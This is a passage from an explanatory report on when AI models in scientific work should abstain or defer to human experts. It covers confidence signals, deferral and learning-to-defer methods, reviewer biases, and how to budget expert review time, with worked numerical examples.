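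The laboratory sets the cut-off with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the new compounds by p-value, smallest first, and takes the top *k* compounds, where *k* is the largest number for which the last p-value is no more than 20% × *k* ÷ 1,000.

| Length of list | Known duds scoring above the last pick | Last p-value | Limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | yes |
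| 20 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.004 | yes |
| 30 | 6 | 0.007 | 0.006 | no |
| 40 | 7 | 0.008 | 0.008 | yes |
| 50 | 12 | 0.013 | 0.010 | no |

If the list of 40 compounds is the longest that passes, the laboratory tests those 40. Seven duds in the calibration set scored above this cut-off, so a new batch of about the same size should have roughly seven duds above it too. Adding one for safety gives eight, which is 20% of 40.

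On the HIV data, Jin and Candès averaged the results over 100 random splits, each with about 8,200 compounds to choose from.

| Limit on false picks | Compounds picked | Actual false picks | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 64.2 | 19.6% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41.0% |

The method kept the share of inactive compounds among its picks within the set limits, but a strict limit missed most of the active compounds. With a looser limit that allows half the picks to be inactive, testing the 240 picks would find about 120 active compounds, compared with about 7 from 240 random tests. If tests are cheap, the looser limit is probably the better choice.

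The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration compounds and the new ones are like random draws from the same pool. A laboratory can ensure this by choosing at random which compounds in its library to test first. If its chemists tested the ones they found most promising, high-scoring duds may be rarer in the calibration set than in the rest of the library, and the picks may then contain more duds than the limit allows. A new chemical family or a new disease target also breaks the assumption.

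The limit also holds only on average, so a single batch can exceed it. The laboratory has to choose the limit before seeing the results, although *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) extends the method to limits chosen afterwards.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

All of these methods need a score to rank outputs by. An image classifier produces one automatically, but a language model that writes a page of reasoning has no obvious equivalent. There are four common options.

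| Signal | How to get it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read off the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment (token) it wrote | Many commercial services hide them |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | It may give nearly the same number every time |
| Agreement | Ask the same question 10 to 50 times and count matching answers | Costs 10 to 50 times as much |
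| A judge | Ask the model again, or a different model, whether the answer is right | The judge may make the same mistake |

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of confidence measures on scientific questions, with 685,000 responses from up to 20 openly available models. Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and did not correlate with accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. Many of those models also put almost all their probability on one answer, whether it was right or wrong. Among models trained to reason at length, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly did not.

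*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is much less encouraging about agreement. Its 53 participants, from a graduate computing course, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. The questions included GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA cases. Accepting only these consistent answers would have raised its accuracy from 48% to just 52%.

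The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when prompted to reason step by step, with an accuracy of 58% overall and 72% on the answers it gave consistently. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, because Müller and colleagues had their models reason at length. They also asked about each answer option separately instead of having the models choose one of four. Both GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the error rates are out of date. But a small follow-up on newer Claude models found the same overconfidence in the strongest of them.

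Token probabilities look better on short factual questions. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured how often each method scores a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. For three small models, the rate was 82% for uncertainty at the first token of the answer, 79% for agreement and 70% for stated confidence. The first token carries most of the content in a one-word answer, whereas most tokens in a long derivation reflect choices of wording.

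The reliability of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The 200 questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, word recall and unknowable facts, so the results provide little direct evidence about science. But they suggest that Müller and colleagues' poor results for stated confidence may not apply to the best commercial models.

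Most of the evidence on judges concerns models judging themselves. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on school science questions. Self-judging reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13 percentage points to 6–8 for one small model, but only from 38 to 32–34 for another. A different model may not be a safer judge, since Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller Claude models tested chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

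Combining signals may reduce calibration error. On 50 GPQA questions, averaging the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and self-judging cut the error to 13 points, from 30 or more for each signal alone. Fifty questions are too few to confirm this, and the combination was no better than agreement alone at predicting which answers were right.

Nearly all these tests use questions with short, known answers. Agreement is harder to apply to hypotheses, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded ideas are the same. It can also be useless for proofs, because fifty attempts to prove a theorem will all end with the same statement, even if every attempt contains a gap.

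### When a stricter cut-off makes things worse

Raising the cut-off helps only if the outputs it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. In the ten-item example, raising it from 81% to 92% removes two correct answers and keeps the confident mistake, so the risk rises from 17% to 25%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy never falls as the cut-off rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it.

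A research team can easily check whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy by sorting outputs that experts have already reviewed into confidence bands and seeing whether accuracy rises from each band to the next. For 10,000 hospital stays that a model had assigned to types of care, accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest.

Doku also asks why the condition fails. The main test used film ratings and based confidence on how many earlier ratings the model had for the user or the film. The table shows the typical error, in stars, as the system drops its least confident predictions.

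| Share of predictions dropped | Error for new users | Error for later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

For new users, the model lacked data, and the number of ratings was a good measure of this. For later ratings, part of the problem was that tastes had changed, and having plenty of old ratings didn't help with that. Dropping a quarter of the predictions gave worse results than accepting them all. Resetting the cut-offs using recent ratings didn't help, because the ranking was wrong.

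Disagreement between models did help as a signal. When Doku trained five versions of the model from different random starting points and dropped the predictions on which they disagreed most, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001. The evidence for failure comes mainly from this one set of film ratings, but a chemistry model could have the same problem if its confidence reflected how many similar compounds it had seen and the laboratory then changed its test.

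### Who is left with the errors

Letting a model abstain can raise its average accuracy while some groups gain less accuracy than others, or lose it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found such disparities in all five image and text datasets they studied. In one dataset, where the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, having it answer only half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

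The cause is often a shortcut. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then be wrong with high confidence about patients who have fluid but no tube, so a confidence cut-off won't send them to a doctor, even though they may not have been diagnosed yet. Jones and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of symmetrical confidence distributions, abstaining on low-confidence cases lowers accuracy on the rest of a group whenever the model starts out wrong about more than half of that group.

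A guaranteed average error rate can hide a much higher rate among rare cases. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 galaxy labels with 20 errors, which meets a 2% limit. If 50 of the galaxies are of a rare type and 15 of the errors are among them, the error rate is 30% for the rare type and about 0.5% for everything else. The catalogue would be of little use to an astronomer studying the rare type.

Jones and colleagues addressed this by training the model to do as well as possible on its worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Abstaining then improved accuracy at a similar rate in every group, though small gaps remained in two datasets. But the method requires group labels for the training data. Astronomers can label known types of galaxy, but not a type that nobody has recognised yet.

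## When is an expert's judgement better than the model's?

The simplest form of Chow's rule assumes that the expert is always right. Real experts are better at some questions than others, so a policy based only on the model's confidence can send them claims they can't help with. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right about each of two claims, and the expert is 95% likely to be right about the first and 60% about the second. Asking her raises expected accuracy by 35 percentage points on the first claim and doesn't change it on the second.

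### The deferral rule

The best policy compares the expert with the model on each claim:

defer when expert's chance of being right − cost of asking > model's chance of being right

The cost of asking is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the cost of asking is 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

| Claim | Model right | Expert right | Gain from asking | Gain minus cost | Decision |
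|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 35 points | +25 | Ask the expert |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 points | −10 | Accept the model's answer |
| C | 80% | 95% | 15 points | +5 | Ask the expert |

No cut-off on the model's confidence can produce these three decisions, because any cut-off that sends claim C to the expert also sends claim B. If the expert is always right, the gain from asking equals the model's chance of being wrong, and the rule reduces to Chow's.

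An expert can be worse than the model on the cases where the model does worst. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

### Training a model to defer

Learning to defer, an approach from Madras and colleagues, needs past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training minimises a joint loss, which counts the model's error on cases it answers and the expert's error on cases it hands over. Earlier methods applied the same penalty to every handover. Madras and colleagues proved that this is a special case of learning to defer, in which the expert is equally good on every case.

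The joint loss also affects what the model learns. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a simple model that has to classify two groups of cases, one of which the expert handles perfectly. If the model is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and may do badly on both. The joint loss lets it leave the expert's group to the expert and concentrate on the other.

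The joint error count is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and can't guide the next adjustment. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that responds to small changes. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the error count, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

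Mozannar and Sontag proved that a multiclass version of Madras and colleagues' loss is not consistent. In one test, a system trained with this version learned never to defer, because the model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same.

Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more category. A model that sorts images into ten categories gets an eleventh output, and its weights on all eleven add up to 100%. For each training example:

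loss = −log(weight on the right category) − log(weight on "defer"), counting the last term only if the expert was right

Over many claims like A, the right category earns credit every time and "defer" earns it 95% of the time, for an average total of 1.95 per claim. The best weight for each option is its share of that total. "Defer" gets 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or 48.7%, and the most likely category gets 0.60 ÷ 1.95, or 30.8%, so the model defers. For claim B, both get 37.5%, so any penalty for deferring would favour using the model's answer.

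In 200 trials on artificial data, one variant of joint training beat a simpler method, which trains the model separately and then compares its confidence with the expert's, by an average of 6.4 points. That variant ignores cases the expert gets right, which gives up the consistency guarantee. The version that keeps the guarantee only matched the simpler method.

In another test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical human labeller using real people's answers on small photographs. The joint method was right 96.3% of the time and the simpler one 95.1%, but the joint method sent 48% of the images to the labeller and the simpler one only about 21%. With even a modest penalty for each question to the labeller, the simpler method would have scored better.

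### Estimating the expert's chance of being right

Dividing the weight on "defer" by the weight on everything else should give the expert's chance of being right. For claim A, 48.7% ÷ 51.3% gives 95%. A perfect expert should get a weight of 50%, but nothing in the training stops the weight from going higher, and a weight of 60% would give an impossible 150% chance of being right.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories of image and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped it at 100%, the estimate was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

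Their solution trains a separate yes-or-no output for each category, plus one for whether the expert will be right. Each output is a separate probability, so the outputs no longer have to add up to a fixed total. The average calibration error fell to 3.0 points, and the new loss is also consistent. Its accuracy was at least competitive with that of the older loss on skin lesions and better on hate speech and Galaxy Zoo images.

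Calibrated estimates are useful because the deferral rule subtracts a penalty for asking the expert. A laboratory that knows both probabilities can change this penalty when its experts get busy, without retraining anything. It can also use the estimates to predict how many errors will remain after review. But Verma and Nalisnick warn that this kind of training may work poorly when data are scarce or one category is very rare, and both conditions are common in scientific discovery.

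### Several experts and few past judgements

When several experts are available, the rule picks the expert or model with the lowest expected loss, counting both mistakes and fees. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right about a compound, a chemist is 90% likely to be right and charges 10 points, and a toxicologist is 97% likely to be right and charges 25. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth one point, the chemist is the best choice, scoring 80 after the fee, compared with 72 for the toxicologist and 60 for the model.

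Consistency assumes a model that can learn any rule, and real models can't. Even when a model could learn a rule that makes no errors, training with any one of several earlier surrogate losses can fail to produce it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) designed losses that avoid this problem when there are several experts, under certain assumptions. Some of these losses train only the rule for choosing an expert and leave an existing model unchanged, which would suit a laboratory that uses a commercial model it cannot retrain.

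A policy can also choose what information to give the expert. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) first find the best extra source of information for each expert, which may be none, and then compare the experts. They show that multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source can favour the wrong expert. Suppose one expert's expected cost is 0.10 unaided and 0.90 with an extra source, while another's is 0.20 either way. The first expert, unaided, is the best choice, but the multiplied loss can favour the second because it counts the 0.90 from a source that nobody would use.

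Montreuil and colleagues' method can learn from records where some of the extra sources are missing, but it needs every expert's unaided answer on every training example. Collecting those answers is cheap if the experts are other models but very expensive if they are people.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) presents a way to train a rule for when to defer to an expert, using few human answers. The system uses a few past judgements from each expert to predict how that expert would do on thousands of other cases, then trains the rule on those predictions. With 100 judgements from each of ten simulated experts, the model and experts together classified about 89% of small photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the model alone and about 82% for the experts alone. The method also worked for experts who were not included in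 its training.

These experts were unusually easy to learn about because each was always right on eight of the ten categories and always wrong on the other two. A handful of judgements per category was enough to identify the two weak ones. Real differences in accuracy are subtler, so a small sample is less reliable. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time would judge five out of five cases correctly about 17% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time would get at least one of five wrong about 41% of the time. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers in the initial sample can badly hurt their method.

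Deferral can also hurt performance when the experts are weak. When each simulated expert knew only two categories, the two versions of the system that adapted to individual experts did 0.9 and 3.6 points worse than the model alone. A version that treated all the experts alike did about 12 points worse. A correct deferral rule would have stopped asking these experts, so the system must have overestimated their ability.

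### What reviewers do with the cases they receive

Most of these methods assume that people judge a deferred case the same way they would have without the AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with 198 people looking for animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Each person saw 80 images that a model had deferred, and the information they received about the model varied.

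Without any message, participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they realised the image was hard and concentrated more. Showing them the model's answer lowered accuracy on average.

When people saw the model's answer but weren't told it had deferred, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and fell by 8.7 points on images it had got wrong. Correct answers had less room to help because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right. Given these figures, showing the answer would help only if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred images, and it was right on 58%.

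The best message probably depends on the task, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold everywhere. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a drawback to announcing that the model has abstained. In that study, 259 clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. When the AI's prediction was wrong, showing it cut the accuracy of those decisions from 62% to 50%. Hiding the wrong prediction recovered part of the loss, but clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained left more conditions untreated than they did without AI.

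The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the AI could abstain whether its prediction for the condition was positive or negative. Some may still have taken an abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. The equivalent in scientific review would be a checker that flags three steps of an argument and gives no output on a fourth.

AI advice can also discourage reviewers from admitting uncertainty. In the three studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice were much less willing to suspend judgement, and paying them for accuracy did not significantly weaken this effect. An "I don't know" option can show the team when to seek another opinion, but only if reviewers are willing to use it.

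### Why reviewers miss rare items

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what share of the items in the queue contain what they are looking for. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

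Even experts miss more targets when the targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe gave expert readers the same mammograms in two settings (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). The readers missed 30% of the cancers when they were mixed into ordinary clinical work and 12% when cancers were common. The effect may be stronger for extremely rare targets. Players of a game who searched for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

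*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. They don't become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. The estimated size of the shift may be too large, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

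Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a test of 60 people, with targets in either 10% or 50% of images. If that conclusion is right, asking reviewers to be less strict won't be enough.

The effect gives a good ranking a second advantage. If half of the 200 labels an astronomer checks are wrong, she sees more errors and is also likely to recognise a larger share of them. By contrast, a random audit sample from a mostly correct catalogue contains few errors, and she may overlook some of those. If 1% of the labels are wrong and she misses 30% of the errors, the audit's estimated error rate will be 0.7%.

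Feedback can help or hurt the detection of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift away from reporting targets when people learned after every image whether they were right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. But short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback, placed among longer stretches without feedback, made people more willing to report targets later. Space Warps' simulated lenses may work in a similar way.

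A deferral rule can also, by itself, skew the mix of cases sent for review. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases to people, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each classify 150 deferred galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When most galaxies in the queue were of one type, people became less accurate on that type, whether it was smooth or not smooth. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves, as students do when the answer to five test questions in a row is "B". Caruso and colleagues describe a similar pattern in classification tasks without feedback, where people start to see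 a rare category in more and more items.

Telling reviewers roughly what mix to expect might reduce this kind of doubt, though it could also make them less alert to rare items. A laboratory could test this with items of both types whose answers are already known.

### From image labels to scientific claims

The evidence for learning to defer comes mostly from labelling images and text, and many of the experts in these studies are simulated. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial decision-makers because real decision data were hard to get. In Verma and Nalisnick's skin-lesion test, the expert was another neural network. Simulated experts don't get tired, change their minds when they see the model's answer or improve with practice, as human experts can.

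Scientific claims also don't fall into the neat categories that make an expert's strengths easy to learn. A laboratory could group claims by subfield and type of check, but each group would need enough claims that the laboratory later found to be true or false.

Bondi and colleagues got the best results by hiding the model's answer, but reviewers of scientific claims usually can't avoid seeing it, because someone checking a proof, for example, has to read the proof. The team can still hide the model's confidence and any AI checker's verdict until the reviewer has decided. A reviewer may also repair a flawed proof or suggest a better experiment, and a rule that counts only right and wrong verdicts leaves out these contributions.

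The most fundamental problem is deciding when an expert is right. The galaxy labels that Pesenti and colleagues treated as correct were again majority votes. When a hypothesis divides a field, training on majority opinion would teach the system to prefer experts who hold the common view and to treat an expert who was right before everyone else as unreliable.

Disagreement between reviewers can help a laboratory estimate how accurate they are. Suppose two equally accurate reviewers separately judge the same yes-or-no claims and agree on 60% of them. If each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, each is right about 72% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each is right less often. When the model is correct on about 80% of such claims, replacing its answers with one reviewer's would make the results worse, and the laboratory would do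 better to use the time for an experiment.

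## How should a fixed number of expert hours be spent?

With a deferral rule, a laboratory decides claim by claim whether an expert would help. But if it has ten expert hours this week and forty hours' worth of claims that would all benefit from review, it has to compare the claims with each other, which means estimating the value of each review.

### What a review is worth

The value of a review is the loss that it can be expected to prevent:

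value of a review = chance the claim is wrong × chance the reviewer catches the error × harm if the error stands × chance that nothing else would catch it in time

Suppose a claim about a protein has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would catch 80% of such errors. If the claim is wrong, relying on it would waste 5 days of the laboratory's own work and 10 days on each of three planned projects that build on it, or 35 days in total. Review therefore saves an expected 0.2 × 0.8 × 35 = 5.6 days. Without the three projects, it would save only 0.8 days. If the projects are planned but the laboratory is about to run a cheap experiment that would expose the error nine times out of ten before they start, review saves about half a day.

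The number of later results that depend on a claim can matter more than how doubtful the claim is. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that an unchecked idea creates no scientific liability while people treat it as provisional, but does once it shapes an experiment or becomes a premise for another claim. By this reasoning, a laboratory can safely leave a long list of speculative hypotheses unread, as long as it reviews each one before anyone builds on it.

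When the default is to drop a candidate, the value of reviewing it is the chance that it is valid, times the chance that the reviewer recognises this, times the benefit of having it. In both cases, a review has value only if it could change what people do next.

### Ten hours, three claims

Suppose an expert has ten hours, and three claims are waiting.

| Claim | Loss prevented | Hours needed | Loss prevented per hour |
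|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Y | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Z | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

The obvious rule of reviewing claims in order of loss prevented per hour can leave expert time unused. With ten hours available, the expert reviews Y and then X, which takes five hours and prevents 13 units of loss. Claim Z needs six hours, so it doesn't fit in the remaining five. If she had skipped Y, she could have reviewed X and Z in exactly ten hours and prevented 17 units.

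Choosing which claims to review in a fixed number of expert hours is what computer scientists call the knapsack problem. A person can compare every combination of three claims by hand. Twenty claims have about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

The simple ratio rule is good enough when each review is short compared with the budget. If the expert has 100 hours and no review takes more than six, the rule leaves fewer than six hours unused, and the total is less than 6% below the best possible. If all reviews take the same time, the rule is exactly right. The harm estimates it uses will usually be off by much more than 6%, so a laboratory with many short reviews gains little from a more sophisticated method. A laboratory needs such a method mainly when a few long reviews, such as proofs or replications, could use up most of the hours.

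The calculation also assumes that the values can be added together. If Z builds on X, the expert should probably read X first, because finding a fatal error in X might make the six hours on Z unnecessary.

### More experts or more screening?

A laboratory can also get more from its experts by giving them a better list to choose from. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derived a limit on how much this can help when a cheap screen scores many candidates and experts check only the best few. In simplified form:

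share of checks that find something ≤ base rate + 0.59 × √(screen quality × candidates screened ÷ checks)

Screen quality is the amount of information, in bits, that a candidate's score gives about whether it is worth checking.

In the earlier example, 1% of 10,000 compounds work and there are 200 tests. Suppose the screen is very weak, with a quality of 0.001 bits per compound, a little over 1% of the information needed to identify the working compounds perfectly.

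| Compounds screened | Tests | Most hits to expect |
|---|---|---|
| None (random tests) | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | about 28 |
| 10,000 | 400 | about 41 |
| 40,000 | 200 | about 55 |

Even a very weak screen could help a lot. Doubling the number of tests less than doubles the hits, because the extra tests go to compounds lower down the list. These figures are upper limits. You shows that when experts can check only a tiny fraction of the candidates, the gain from screening a larger pool depends on how the scores are spread. If a few candidates score far above the rest, a larger pool can help greatly. If the scores follow a bell curve, each tenfold increase in the pool adds roughly the same modest amount.

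### Dividing claims among several experts

When several experts are available, sending each claim to the person best suited to review it can waste that person's time. Suppose a chemist and a toxicologist each have time to review one of two claims.

| | Chemist right | Toxicologist right |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Claim 2 | 90% | 60% |

If the chemist takes claim 1, where she is most accurate, the toxicologist has to take claim 2, and they can expect 1.55 correct judgements between them. If they swap, they can expect 1.80. The chemist should therefore take claim 2, where her advantage over the toxicologist is largest, even though she is slightly less likely to be right about it than about claim 1.

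*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that makes this kind of assignment for a whole batch of cases at once. It first estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case. A solver then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected loss from mistakes, given how many cases each expert can take that day. The system can be trained with only one expert's answer per case, which is what ordinary workplace records contain, whereas many earlier methods need every expert's answer on every training case.

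The limits enter only at this last step, so the team doesn't have to retrain anything when an expert is on holiday. Alves and colleagues also train the model on all cases. Joint training lets a model leave some types of case to the experts, so it never learns to handle them and would do badly on a day when the experts were away.

The test used bank account applications that software had flagged as possible fraud, with nine simulated analysts and about 2,900 past decisions from each. The comparison method gave each case to the analyst with the highest estimated chance of being right, or to the next best if that analyst was full. The new system reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the comparison method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random, because its estimates of who would be right were too poor for better assignment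 to make up for them.

Such a system may also be unfair to good reviewers. If it sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than the other analysts. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new data on whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

### Putting a price on an expert's time

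Claims often arrive one at a time and have to be assigned before a full batch is available. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best policy in this case is to give each person or model a penalty, then assign each task to whichever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that penalty.

Assigning a task to the expert carries a penalty that depends on how scarce her time is. The right penalty gives her exactly as much work as she can handle. Nobody knows it in advance, so Wu and colleagues raise and lower it with a counter. If the expert should get 10% of the tasks, the counter goes up by 0.9 whenever she gets one and down by 0.1 whenever she doesn't, but never below zero. The system also learns from the results which tasks each person or model is good at.

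In one test, two models had learned to classify medical images from different hospitals, and the system divided images from a third hospital between them. It made fewer mistakes than random assignment at every split the researchers tried. With an equal split, it got about 23% of the images wrong, compared with 16% for a benchmark that had no workload limits and had learned each model's strengths from all the test data. Workload limits and having to learn those strengths during the task therefore both increase errors. The system also beat random assignment when it divided noisy photographs between a person and a neural network.

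Handing out tasks in batches of 100 gave a modest further improvement. Very small batches made it hard to keep to the limits, and very large ones delayed learning.

These tests assume that the right answer is known immediately after each decision, which is rare in science. This method and that of Alves and colleagues also measure expert capacity in cases rather than hours, so a two-minute check uses as much capacity as a two-day one. A laboratory whose reviews vary in length would need to measure capacity in hours, as in the ten-hour example.

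### When there is a queue

When experts are busy, Saketos and colleagues replace the cost of a review in Chow's rule with the marginal cost of a deferral, which is the cost of the review itself plus all the extra waiting that it is expected to cause. The best policy defers when the expected cost of an error is greater than this marginal cost, or equivalently:

defer when model's chance of being right < 1 − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ cost of an error)

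Suppose an error costs 100.

| State of the queue | Marginal cost of deferral | Answers that go to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | Those less than 90% likely to be right |
| Long | 40 | Those less than 60% likely to be right |
| Full | No room | None |

The policy depends on the length of the queue at that moment, so a fixed cut-off can't reproduce it.

The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start and can be estimated only from the cases that experts review. The system therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. This sends more cases to experts early on and keeps the system from skipping review because the model got a few answers right by luck.

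Saketos and colleagues tested the policy on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions, using small Qwen models that answered each question 20 times. The confidence score was the share of answers that matched. Experts could finish about one review for every three questions that arrived. The researchers measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the model's true accuracy from the start.

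On the mathematics problems, treating the confidence score as the probability of being right worked about as well as learning over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, doing this had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. The score was nearly useless there, and even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. Accounting for the queue generally reduced regret by a wide margin when work arrived faster than experts could review it, but made little difference when they could answer immediately.

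Two assumptions limit how far a laboratory can apply these results. The first is that experts are always right. If an expert is right only 90% of the time, a review prevents less harm, and the cut-off with a long queue drops from 60% to 50%. Some of the answers the system learns from would also be wrong. The second assumption is that all errors are equally harmful, so a claim that ten projects depend on gets no priority over one that nobody uses. A laboratory could fix this by using a different error cost for each claim. With a marginal cost of 40, a claim with an error cost of 400 should go to an expert unless it is at least 90% likely to be right.

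### When experts get tired

A long session can also make the expert less accurate. Radiologists in a 1997 study detected 78% of what they were looking for at the start of a session and 66% after reading 100 mammograms in a row. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses this study to check FALCON, a deferral system that accounts for fatigue.

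FALCON assumes that an expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks and then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. With one of the paper's example curves and a session of 200 images, her accuracy would change as follows.

| Images reviewed so far | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 60 | 94% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 140 | 51% |

The model in the main test was right 65% of the time. On this curve, the expert's accuracy would fall below 65% after about 108 images, but an ordinary deferral rule would keep sending her images as if she were still fresh.

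FALCON counts the cases the expert has reviewed and bases each decision on both the image and the count. It learns by trial and error in simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct answer and a penalty if the share of deferred cases falls outside a set range. It therefore learns to save the expert for cases where she will help most, and to rely on the model once she is tired.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on photographs in 100 categories. The table gives each method's average accuracy over all possible divisions of the work, from the expert doing everything to the model doing everything.

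| How quickly the expert tires | Best other method | FALCON | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 78.8% | 79.6% | 0.8 points |
| Normally | 73.1% | 76.9% | 3.8 points |
| Rapidly | 67.4% | 72.4% | 5.0 points |

Here each method had trained on the same pattern of fatigue it was tested on. When the pattern varied from session to session, FALCON led by 0.9 to 3.0 points across four sets of images. It also led on images of colon tissue when the simulated experts' performance declined as the radiologists' had.

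All the experts were simulated, and their errors followed the kind of curve that FALCON was designed for. In the simulation, every case is equally tiring and nobody recovers until the next session, so the system can't learn when to suggest a break. These curves are also little help in predicting how accuracy changes for a mathematician who checks two proofs a day, because her work is very different from classifying 200 images. For quick, repetitive reviews, a laboratory could get part of the benefit by limiting session length and putting the most valuable cases near the start, after a short warm-up.

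### Epistemic triage

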